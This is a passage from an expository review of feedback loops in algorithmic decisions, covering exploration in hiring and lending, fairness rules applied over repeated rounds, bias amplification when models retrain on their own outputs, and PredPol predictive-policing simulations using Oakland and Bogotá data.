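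The researchers concede that releasing prisoners at random may not be practical. They suggest that randomly assigning cases to judges can have a similar effect, since a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would keep in prison. This works only where judges disagree. If nearly all judges refuse parole to convicted murderers, random assignment reveals little about what such prisoners would do if released.

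For policing, *Decision making with limited feedback* assumes that each officer can catch one crime a day and that the goal is to miss as few crimes as possible. Nobody observes the missed crimes, but a department can count the officers who found nothing. Suppose three districts have 2, 1 and 4 crimes. If the department sends them 1, 3 and 0 officers, it misses five crimes and two officers find nothing. If it sends all four officers to the last district, it misses three crimes and every officer finds one. Both counts fall by two, because the difference between them is always the number of crimes minus the number of officers. An algorithm can therefore learn from the visible count. Over time, its average result becomes at least as good as that of the best fixed deployment. That deployment may not be proportional to crime, so this method has a different goal from the filter.

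How much a department must explore also depends on what it assumes about the crime it doesn't see. In the precision model of Elzayn and colleagues, where officers go straight to offenders, ten officers who find ten crimes cannot tell whether the district had ten or a hundred. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how crime varies from day to day, no algorithm can guarantee offenders a nearly equal chance of being caught in every district unless it sends each district in turn as many officers as half its population, for many days. Otherwise, it could miss rare days with very high crime.

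They avoid this by assuming that daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, which is fully determined by its average. Days with officers to spare then provide information about days when there were too few. Each day, their algorithm uses the deployment that looks best under the fairness rule. Its only safeguard is to repeat the previous day's deployment if the new one would leave a district without officers.

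They tested the algorithm on recorded crime from 21 Philadelphia districts, with 500 officers and an average of 564 crimes a day. It came close to the best fair deployment well before the end of 2,000 simulated days. It underestimated crime in every district, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.9975 with the correct ones, so the division of officers was about right. They treated recorded incidents as the true amount of crime, so the test could not detect errors caused by unreported crime.

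A little exploration also helps in inventory planning, where a shop that sells out never learns how many more customers wanted the product. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) finds that additional sales data censored in this way stop helping after only tens of observations, but that very limited exploration lets a shop do nearly as well as with complete data.

### Hiring people the model is unsure about

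In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. They trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used each to choose whom to interview from the 2018 and early 2019 applicants. One algorithm picked the people most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for applicants whose education, experience or demographic traits were unusual in the training data, because the model was less certain about them. The researchers retrained both algorithms after every 100 applicants.

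| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm increased the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees almost sixfold compared with the other algorithm, although it had no diversity target. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. They also tried a quota that made the other algorithm's choices match the applicant pool, but only about 10% of the people it chose would have been hired. The researchers attribute this low rate to the quota's rigid timing, which required it to fill places from each group in every batch of 100 applicants.

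The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the applicants they chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting, which let interviewed applicants stand in for similar ones the recruiters had rejected. They checked that everyone the algorithms chose had some chance of being interviewed. They also checked whether recruiters were using information missing from the data. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters did not choose better candidates than lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not using such information.

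The benefit of learning itself is less clear. The algorithms could retrain only on applicants whom the company had actually interviewed, and neither showed clear signs of learning over the 16 months. In a simulation where Black applicants became steadily more likely to be hired, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the other one. If the applicants it chose in order to explore had turned out to be weaker candidates, its bonuses would have shrunk and the gain in diversity would not have lasted. The study also measured success by the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased.

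### Who bears the risk

When an employer explores, it mainly uses staff time on interviews, and the applicant gets an opportunity. Exploring is riskier for both sides in lending, since the lender may lose its money and a borrower who defaults may find it harder to get credit later. Still, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) argues that lenders who never approve applicants below their cutoff can end up setting it too high and selecting too few people from minority groups. It proposes exploring within limits, which eventually raises profits in its model.

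Small loans are another way to limit the risk. In a Nigerian experiment described by Innovations for Poverty Action, a digital lender automatically approved a random half of applicants, whatever their credit scores. It capped first loans at randomly chosen amounts between about $3 and $36, and people who repaid on time could borrow again. Exploration can have little effect on performance even without such caps. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the collector's performance score by about half a percent. The simulation did not measure the effect on cash from full settlements.

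With bail and parole, the main risk of exploration falls on people who have no say in the decision, because someone released as an experiment may harm them. But refusing to explore keeps some people in jail who would have committed no crime, and because they are never released, no record shows the mistake. In policing, exploration means that residents of a quiet district may face extra patrols and stops so that the department can measure crime there.

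Where exploration is unacceptable, researchers can try to fill in the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method depends on assumptions nobody can verify. For example, a judge may have noticed something in court that the data do not include. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data may support only a range of values for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. Exact values require that judges use no such hidden information and that every type of defendant has some chance of release.

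Valdrighi and colleagues build this uncertainty into training. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a range for the chance of repayment and trains the model against roughly the worst case in that range. This limits how far the model can differ from one trained on complete data, and the limit tightens as the ranges narrow. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as training on complete data. But a lender that knows nothing about the people it rejects has to use a range from 0% to 100%, which makes the limit loose.

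## Fairness rules applied round after round

A lender with better estimates of who would repay a loan may still treat groups differently, so another remedy is to add a fairness rule to every round of decisions. *Demographic parity* requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. *Equal opportunity* applies the same requirement only to applicants who would repay. Both rules apply to one round at a time, and a lender that meets them in every round can still leave a group worse off.

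### What a loan does to a credit score

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to two groups. An applicant's credit score determines their chance of repaying. Repayment earns the bank interest and raises the borrower's score, while default costs the bank money and lowers the score. People who don't get a loan keep the same score. The bank sets a score cutoff for each group to earn as much money as it can while meeting the fairness rule, if there is one.

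In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a score and default takes away 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the average change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

so a loan helps the borrower on average only if p is above two-thirds. Someone with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, someone with a 70% chance gains 7.5, and someone with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

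If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs a higher chance of repayment, 80%, to break even. A bank that only wants profit therefore never lowers a group's average score, but it turns away people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, whom a loan would help. A fairness rule helps the group if it lowers the cutoff into that range, but harms it if the cutoff falls too far below 67%.

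In an invented minority, 20 out of 100 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest first.

| Loans per 100 members | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12 |
| 60 | +4.5 |
| 72 | 0 |
| 80 | −3 |

Without a rule, the bank makes 20 loans. Suppose 80 out of 100 people in the majority have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Under demographic parity, the bank must approve both groups at the same rate. If the minority makes up 18% of the population, the most profitable rate is 80%, because refusing good majority borrowers would cost more than making bad loans to the minority. The minority's average score then falls by 3 points. If the minority makes up 40%, those bad loans cost too much, so the bank chooses a rate of 40%. This is the best possible rate for the minority,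 but the bank refuses half of the majority's good borrowers.

Equal opportunity does slightly worse than demographic parity in the 18% case. Nearly half of the minority members who would repay are among the 60 riskiest people, so the bank has to approve about 85 of every 100 members to reach enough of them. As a result, the average score falls by 4.8 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each improve a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, and that neither rule is always better. When the bank would otherwise approve a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group, demographic parity never reduces lending to the disadvantaged group, but equal opportunity can if inequality within that group is high.

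### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with repayment rates for black and white borrowers, and set the groups' shares of the population at 18% and 82%. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as profit maximization did. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank broke even only on borrowers with about a 91% chance of repaying, and neither rule lowered the group's average score. A bank this cautious turns away many people whom a loan would help, so a fairness rule can do more good.

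The scores were real, but the researchers chose the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. If a default lowered a score by 300 points instead, a loan would help only borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. The bank also breaks even at 80% in the first case, so any rule that made it lend more widely would lower scores. But a bank may underestimate how reliably a group repays, and probably will if it has seldom lent to that group. Liu and colleagues show that such errors widen the range of cases in which a fairness rule helps.

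### From one round to many

The lending model covers a single round. In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) ran a version of it for many rounds, with each round's repayments and defaults changing the scores the bank saw next. According to SwissCognitive's *Google's new ML fairness gym has a clear mission* (2020), the lender bound by equal opportunity sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group and lent too much to its members. Those members' scores fell more than the other group's, which widened the gap. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), summarizing the result in *Simulating Eutopia*, say the profit-maximizing lender did not cause this harm. In the one-round simulation with real scores, the two lenders had looked about equally good for the disadvantaged group.

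Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, reports a second finding from the same work, that equal opportunity in every round does not ensure equal opportunity overall. For example, a lender could approve the same share of each group's would-be repayers every year, 50% in the first year and 90% in the second. If group A has 100 would-be repayers in the first year and 20 in the second, and group B has the reverse, the lender approves 57% of group A's and 83% of group B's over the two years. An auditor could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they checked each year or the two-year total.

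Equality can also be temporary. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal advantages are equal on average in the long run, but they drift apart by chance for a while and then converge again. If network effects give one group even a very small advantage, the separation can last. A regulator that lifted a rule as soon as the groups were equal might therefore have to bring it back.

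### Expectations that confirm themselves

Unlike a credit score, which changes after the lender's decision, skills can change before an employer's decision, because people decide whether to train according to how they expect employers to treat them. Coate and Loury modeled this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, employers want to give a better job only to skilled workers, but they see just a worker's group and an imperfect test result. If they believe that a group has fewer skilled members, they demand a better result from it. Training may then do less to improve a worker's chances, so fewer members train and the belief comes true, even if the groups began with identical abilities.

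In a simplified version, skilled workers pass the test 40% of the time and get an unclear result 60% of the time. Unskilled workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and fail otherwise. Employers promote anyone they consider at least 75% likely to be skilled. Training costs are spread evenly across workers, from zero to the full value of the better job, so the share who train equals the amount by which training raises a worker's chance of promotion.

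| Employers' belief about the group | Chance that a worker with an unclear result is skilled | Promotion after an unclear result | Chance of promotion without and with training | Share who train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% skilled | 92% | Yes | 20% and 100% | 80% |
| 40% skilled | 67% | No | 0% and 40% | 40% |

Both beliefs are correct and persist. Employers promote 84% of the first group and 16% of the second. No single employer can change this by treating the second group better, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet.

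Suppose the government requires employers to promote the same share of each group. Coate and Loury prove that this must end the stereotype if a tougher standard always leads to fewer promotions, even after workers adjust how much they train. Equal promotion rates are then possible only with equal standards, and equal standards lead to equal training. As a rough guide, they expect this condition to hold when the test reveals little about skill, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even when it is rewarded most.

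Neither condition holds in the example. If the second group makes up 10% of workers, the cheapest option for employers is to keep promoting 84% of the first group and match that rate by promoting two-thirds of the second group's members who fail the test. Favoring a small group costs employers little, as it did the bank. But training now raises a second-group member's chance of promotion by only 27 percentage points, so the share who train falls from 40% to 27%. Employers must then promote even more members who fail, and the share who train falls to 22% and eventually to 20%. The gap in skills ends up wider than before, even though promotion rates are equal.

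The numbers are invented, but Coate and Loury show that their model can produce this kind of decline. Requiring employers to apply the same test standard to both groups would prevent it, but that is hard to enforce because a regulator can rarely see everything an employer considered. Coate and Loury suggest that paying workers a reward for advancing would be more reliable than pressing employers to promote them, since it would not lower the standard.

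### When equal decisions drive people away

Zhang and colleagues tested four rules in their version of the model in which users leave: the same cutoff for everyone, demographic parity, a form of equal opportunity that equalizes false positives, and equal average loss. When people leave because of errors, the first three do not stop the feedback. In some simulations, a group became a small minority of users even though most newcomers belonged to it. Under equal loss, both groups leave at the same rate, so the ratio of their sizes settles at the ratio of their newcomers.

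A fairness rule can even create the problem. If a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, a perfectly accurate medical test used without a rule makes no errors, and nobody leaves. Demographic parity requires the test to flag the same share of both groups. If the first group is larger, the lowest average error comes from flagging 30% of everyone, which causes false alarms for 20% of the second group and no errors for the first. If people leave at the same rate as they suffer errors, the second group loses a fifth of its members each round, while the first loses none.

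Demographic parity would better suit a service that people leave because it rejects them. The rule has to equalize whatever makes people stay, which in practice is probably a mixture of things. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the decline can accelerate when the decisions slowly change a group's makeup, for example because its worst-served members leave first.

Equal loss preserves the ratio between groups but not their sizes. In the earlier speech recognizer example without retraining, the company could meet the rule by raising the majority's error rate from 5% to the minority's 15%. The majority would then shrink from 18,000 users to 6,000, which would give the correct ratio of 9 to 1 without improving service for anyone in the minority.

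*Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates loan applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. When the lender followed no fairness rule, its results appeared to become fairer, but only because disadvantaged applicants had stopped applying.

### Optimizing for the long run

Since rules about decisions can fail in these ways, a lender could target the outcome directly. Liu and colleagues propose maximizing the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the lending example, the bank would make 40 loans per 100 minority members, and the group would gain 12 points. If the profit on a repaid loan is one unit, the bank's expected profit on those 100 people would fall from 10 units to zero, compared with a loss of 60 units under demographic parity at 80%. The bank would need to know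 how repayment and default affect scores, but not how the other group is doing.

Applying a fairness rule over many rounds requires more information than applying it once. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) proposes choosing a lending policy based on the long-term state it will produce. In a simulation that started from real credit scores, loan and repayment rates differed widely between the two groups for the first 20 steps but ended up close together. People who apply during those early steps face the disparity before it narrows.

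Palit and colleagues also let the lender's decisions affect who applies. Their simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on US census data, and the men start out wealthier. Repaid loans increase wealth, and people apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received approvals. The lender learns by trial and error, using a method that accounts for how applicants respond to its policy. The table gives averages over ten runs.

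| What the lender maximizes | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.5 | 1,181 |
| Profit minus a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.4 | 1,087 |
| Profit minus a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.9 | 47 |

The lender with the equal-opportunity penalty soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates. The penalty then had no further effect, and the lender went back to maximizing profit. Men applied about four times as often as women and received about four times as many loans per person, while women gradually stopped applying. The wealth penalty, by contrast, continued to have an effect because the gap would otherwise have reopened.

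A lender that used the same wealth penalty but ignored applicants' responses did much worse. It overcorrected, and women's wealth grew about five times as much as men's. As a result, its profit was about 0.4 million and the gap was 745.

These results depend on the simulator's assumptions. In the simulator, defaulting does not make a borrower poorer, so lending too widely cannot do the kind of harm it does in the model of Liu and colleagues. With a realistic penalty for default, closing the gap might require more selective lending. The researchers also chose how strongly approvals encourage new applications.

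A real lender would have to estimate that response, and Palit and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Ordinary credit records come from a single approval policy and do not follow repeated interactions, so they cannot show how people would react to a different policy. Testing policies likely to harm a protected group would be unethical and could break fair-lending rules. *FairSense* (2025) simulates lending, opioid risk scoring and predictive policing under many settings. It takes its assumptions from earlier studies and describes the results as a "what-if" analysis. A developer can use such an analysis to find which unknown responses matter most and measure those first.

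## Models retrained on their own outputs

In the lending and hiring models, people respond to a system's decisions: they default, train for jobs or stop applying. A gap between groups can also widen without these responses if a model's own labels, text or images enter its next training set.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of people seen from behind, 60 labeled "woman" and 40 labeled "man", and nothing in the pictures helps a model tell which is which. A model that always gives the likelier label will label everyone "woman", just as the first section's image tagger labeled every health worker a nurse. If 100 new photographs with the model's labels replace the old dataset, the split goes from 60:40 to 100:0. A model that picks labels at random, in proportion to the data, keeps the split at 60:40 on average, but it is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) instead of 60%.

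Even with sampling in proportion, the 60:40 split drifts by chance. With 100 labels per round, the share of "woman" typically moves by about 5 points in a round, and the next model copies the new share. Nothing returns the share to 60%, so one of the labels eventually disappears, after roughly 135 rounds on average. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. Small groups can vanish much sooner. A group with one example in 100 has a 37% chance of having none in the next round, after which it cannot return. With 10,000 examples per round, a group with a 1% share will almost certainly not vanish in one round, and the drift is a hundred times slower.

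### Where the limit on amplification comes from

The first section gave a limit that Taori and Hashimoto prove for systems that mix human and model labels. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let δ be the most by which one training run can shift some measure, such as the share of people labeled "woman", away from its value in the training data. If the data are already off by d, the model's outputs are off by at most d + δ. Suppose the next dataset consists of m new human-labeled examples, which have no error, and k model-labeled ones. Then, at worst,

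next d = k/(m + k) × (d + δ).

This settles at d = (k/m) × δ. A model trained on those data adds another δ, so its outputs are off by at most (m + k)/m × δ. Taori and Hashimoto's own procedure keeps old data in the dataset and adds new data, so it approaches the same limit more slowly.

Human labels help because only the fraction k/(m + k) of the existing error carries over to the next round. Sampling helps by keeping δ small. A model that has learned the proportions accurately and samples from them has a δ close to zero, whereas the model that labels everyone "woman" is immediately off by 40 points.

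Some classifiers behave like samplers even though they always give their top label. Other researchers had conjectured from experiments that a network that fits every training example, including the unusual ones, tends to reproduce the mix of labels among pictures it cannot tell apart. This conjecture is called distributional generalization.

### Experiments with pictures and text

Taori and Hashimoto first tested the limit on small pictures, half of which showed dogs. They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the model classified as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the previous round's model labeled 80% of the additions, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half of them. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset had grown tenfold.

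The second task was to identify who is doing what in a photograph. In activities where women predominate, such as cooking, 70% of the human labels were female. The first model gave a female label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model had labeled 80% of the added data, and to 95% when it had labeled half. Feedback added only 5 to 7 points to the 20 from the first training run, but it cut the share of male labels from 10% to between 3% and 5%. In activities where men predominate, the bias grew toward male labels, so much of the change could cancel out in a count over all activities.

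The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences over 13 rounds, with the model writing 80% of the new completions. Taori and Hashimoto compared *nucleus sampling*, which draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, with *beam search*, which looks for the most likely completion as a whole. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the theoretical limit, which depends on a stability that beam search does not guarantee. Feedback can also lower a measure. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, although 23% of the human text was toxic.

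Training the model five times as long, until it nearly memorized its data, made beam search behave more like sampling and reduced the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, and the model's rate of repeating memorized text rose from 11% to 25%. This experiment supports the argument for sampling but does not test whether sampling protects minorities, because neither toxicity nor repetition concerns a group of people.

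### Groups that vanish from generated images

In Taori and Hashimoto's image experiments, the photographs always came from the same source, so a model could mislabel a group but could not remove it from the data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested what happens when models generate the images as well as the labels. They built a chain of image generators, each trained on images from the one before, and a chain of classifiers, each trained on labels from the one before. They used two digit datasets, with the digits colored red or green to create artificial groups, and two face datasets, CelebA and FairFace.

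In a version where one generator supplied all the images and only the labels passed from one generation to the next, accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and differences in error rates between the groups grew. A classifier that identified gender in FairFace fell from 57% accuracy to chance within ten generations. On CelebA, accuracy was close to chance almost immediately because the first generator already misrepresented the photographs. The results on faces are therefore due more to weak generators than to repeated feedback.

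In CelebA, a chain of generators eventually stopped producing images of men, the smaller group, who made up 42% of the original photographs. But a collapsing chain does not always remove the smaller group. In FairFace, the images deteriorated while the balance of groups held. In one collection of digits, the images turned into blurs resembling an 8, and both colors survived. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that the outcome is hard to predict. One reason is that such a chain ends with nearly identical images, so the result depends on which group those images resemble.

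A developer who compares each classifier only with its predecessor's labels could easily miss the decline, because accuracy looks close to 100%. In one collection of digits, the gap in error rates between groups stayed below 6 percentage points on average in every generation by this measure, but it grew to more than 20 points when measured against the original labels.

### Sampling to correct the balance

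Wyllie and colleagues also tested a correction inspired by *algorithmic reparation*, a proposal by Davis and colleagues to use models to redress past harm instead of treating existing data as neutral. The correction draws about 25% more examples than each training batch needs. From these, it fills equal quotas for every combination of group and label where possible, then fills any remaining places at random.

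The small surplus limits how much the method can correct in one generation. With two groups and two labels, each quota is 25% of the batch, so a group-label combination must make up at least 20% of the draw to fill its quota. One that makes up 15% of the draw gets only about 19% of the batch from the quota step. But the correction can build up over generations, because each model learns from a slightly more balanced set.

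When only labels passed down the chain, the method reduced the gaps between groups on both digit datasets and on CelebA. It did not help on FairFace, where the first generator produced too few convincing non-white faces. The method also requires a group label for each image, and the classifier that supplied the race labels for FairFace was right only 62% of the time. When generators formed the chain, applying the quotas to the generators usually worked better than applying them to the classifiers. This preserved more of the minority in CelebA but could not keep the groups equal. Repeatedly selecting the same small group can also expose it to more of the models' errors. Wyllie and colleagues stress that equal quotas only simulate reparation, and that actual reparation would require knowledge of a particular use and its history.

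### Replacing old data or adding to them

Wyllie and colleagues replaced the old images with generated ones in each round, while Taori and Hashimoto kept all the earlier data. The table shows how much this difference affects the model that labels everyone "woman". The dataset starts with 100 examples, split 60:40, and each round brings 100 new ones.

| Old data | Human share of new labels | "Woman" after 1 round | After 10 rounds | Long run |
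|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kept | None | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| Replaced | 20% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Kept | 20% | 76% | 89% | 92% |

Keeping old data slows the change, especially when the archive is large. If the dataset started with 10,000 examples, ten rounds without human labels would raise the share only to 64%. But the long-run result depends on what fraction of the new labels come from humans, because the original examples become a smaller and smaller part of the dataset.

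Keeping old data helps more when a model samples labels in proportion to their shares. If each round adds 100 sampled labels to the original 100, the split settles, as in the urn model when both districts have equal crime rates. The share of "woman" typically ends up within about 4 points of 60%, and no label disappears. Fresh human labels also stop the drift. If they make up 20% of the data and the old data are replaced, the share keeps fluctuating but typically stays within about 8 points of 60%.

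A larger archive can also slow the growth of bias by improving the model. When Taori and Hashimoto trained each new dog classifier on 50,000 pictures drawn at random from the growing archive, the bias grew more than when they used the whole archive.

Studies disagree about *model collapse*, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose rare content and eventually quality. The severe results mostly come from experiments that replace human data, and other work finds that enough human data prevents or weakens the collapse. But preventing collapse does not necessarily protect a group from increasingly skewed labels. In the experiment with photographs of activities, all the human data stayed in the archive and people supplied half of each round's new labels, yet the share of female labels still rose from 90% to 95%.

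### Recent experiments on medical images and biographies

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained generators of chest X-rays only on the previous generation's images. By the fourth generation, the female share had fallen from 47% to 31%, and ages had become concentrated around 60. They describe this as "effectively erasing" female patients, which overstates a fall to almost a third. The fall is still far larger than random drift would produce, since with 1,000 images per generation, drift would typically move the share by about 3 points over four generations.

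He et al. also found that making real images 25% to 75% of the data countered the shift towards men, but generating more synthetic images did not. That failure is to be expected if the generator systematically underproduces women, because a larger sample reduces chance drift but not systematic error.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured a language model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies, not the two groups' shares of the text. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, evenly divided among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training, either by continuing the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written one or by imitating three human-written examples. After each round, they asked the model to choose between two professions for each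 real biography. The table shows the typical accuracy gap, in percentage points, between men and women in the same profession. The gap was 13.2 before training included any synthetic text.

| Training text | Model in each round | Lowest gap | Highest gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | Continued | 11.3 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Continued human openings | Continued | 15.4 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
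| Continued human openings | Restarted | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Imitated examples | Continued | 13.5 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Imitated examples | Restarted | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap was above its starting value in every round with synthetic text, but it did not grow steadily. Where it fell back to 13.5, overall accuracy had also dropped from 80% to 72%, so the gap may have narrowed because the model became worse for both groups. Results for single professions varied more. With continued openings and no restarts, the model recognized female nurses more often than male nurses, and the difference grew from 9 to 43 points.

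In the same setup, the gap rose by almost 3 points in the first round while the score on a general knowledge test barely changed. A developer who watched only general performance would have missed the increase. The knowledge score later fell from 42% to 32%, but it also fell to 35% when the model was trained on human text alone, so much of the decline came from repeated training on a small collection of text.

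### How closely the experiments match real training

Several of these setups are deliberately harsh. Wyllie and colleagues call it a worst case to take all synthetic data from the preceding model. The web mixes content from many models, whose errors may partly cancel out. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares faces from eight image generators. Four produced mostly men, and two produced more than 80% women. But all eight favored people aged 20 to 39, who made up more than 80% of the faces from six of them. Mixing their images would therefore reduce the gender imbalance but leave older people scarce. The comparison covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether either imbalance is growing.

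Proskurina and colleagues caution that larger models may respond differently and that filtering synthetic text could change the results. People also choose which outputs to publish, but Taori and Hashimoto's procedure does not include this step.

The speech recognizer whisper-large-v3, described in the first section, is closer to their experiments. Its predecessor transcribed 80% of the audio used to train it, the same proportion as in their harsher setting. The predecessor generated only the transcripts, not the audio, so the process could pass on transcription errors for an accent without removing speakers with that accent from the data. There was also only one round of retraining, compared with 16 or 90 in the experiments.

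In other ways, real conditions could be worse than the experiments. Taori and Hashimoto hold the model-made share of new data constant, but it may rise over time. Their human labels are also free of the model's influence, but some people paid to label data appear to use language models to do it, as Wyllie and colleagues note, and others may have absorbed a model's bias. Developers can mark model output to try to keep it out of the data. Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried that their system would learn from its own translations online.

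## Simulations built on city crime data

Researchers have also simulated predictive policing on larger maps, using police records or surveys of crime victims. Several used a published version of PredPol, the commercial program on which Ensign and colleagues tested their filter. These simulations can include many neighborhoods and officers, but researchers still have to decide how a patrol affects what the police record, and they have made very different choices.

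### How PredPol makes a forecast

PredPol divides a city into small cells and treats crimes a little like earthquakes, which can trigger aftershocks nearby. A burglar may return to a street where a break-in succeeded, or a gang may retaliate for a shooting. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, describe several versions of the formula. In the simplest, which the developers tested with police in Los Angeles and Kent,

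forecast for a cell = μ + the sum, over its past crimes, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime).

Here μ is the cell's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω determines how fast the effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.10 crimes a day, θ is 0.3 and the effect halves every week. If a crime then occurs in a cell with no recent crime, the cell's forecast rises from 0.10 to 0.13, and a week later it falls to about 0.115.

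The program estimates μ, θ and ω from crime records. For each recorded crime, it calculates the probability that the crime belonged to the background and the probability that each earlier crime triggered it. It then uses these probabilities to update the three estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In a cell with r recorded crimes a day, aftershocks account for about θ × r and the background for the rest, so the forecasts average out to r. The formula alone therefore does not exaggerate differences between cells. But it has no term for where the police were, so three drug crimes that a patrol discovers raise the forecast as much as three burglaries that residents report.

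### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland because surveys provide information about it independent of the police. They combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, and estimated that the rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland. The police records, however, were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

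Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol on the records for every day of 2011. The program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. This first test had no feedback, because the simulated patrols did not change the records. It shows that the program would have sent police back to the places where they had already recorded the most drug crime.

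In a second test, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever PredPol sent police and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. Predicted crime became more concentrated in the targeted cells than without the additions. The test's design limits this feedback loop because the extra crimes are 20% of the actual count, so a cell's records can never exceed the police's own figures by more than 20%.

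The estimate of drug use assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a post for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Critics objected that people often use drugs elsewhere. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. This only partly answers the objection, because a party may be far from home and the other incidents included drug sales. An estimate based on national survey rates could easily miss a local drug market. The second test avoids this problem because it does not require knowing where drug use occurs.

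PredPol's makers also said that the program used neither arrests nor drug offenses. Lum says that the Oakland data were crime reports, which included incidents without an arrest, and that any police records will reflect uneven policing or uneven reporting. She and Isaac chose drug crime because they could check it against a survey. She also points out that a forecasting competition run by the US National Institute of Justice required predictions of drug crime.

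The strength of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*, cite research in which victims or witnesses reported around 80% of crimes and police on the scene reported about 6%. If police discoveries made up 6% of the records in the urn model's two Oakland districts, the busier district would get about 57.1% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. The distortion could be far larger for drug possession, which victims seldom report.

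### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Crime records that leave out arrests can still be unfair, because victims in some districts report crimes less often than victims in others. Akpinar and colleagues used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, which asked whether they had been victims of crime that year and had told the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported the crime.

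The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched these rates, then removed the unreported ones. They fitted a model similar to PredPol's to about four years of the data and had it mark the 50 highest-risk one-square-kilometer cells on each of 189 days. When the model had data on all crimes, it marked about the right number of cells in each district. When it had data on only the reported crimes, it made large errors in some districts.

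| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who reported the crime | 13% | 28% |
| Reporting victims per 1,000 residents | 23 | 36 |
| Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number | 20% | 126% |

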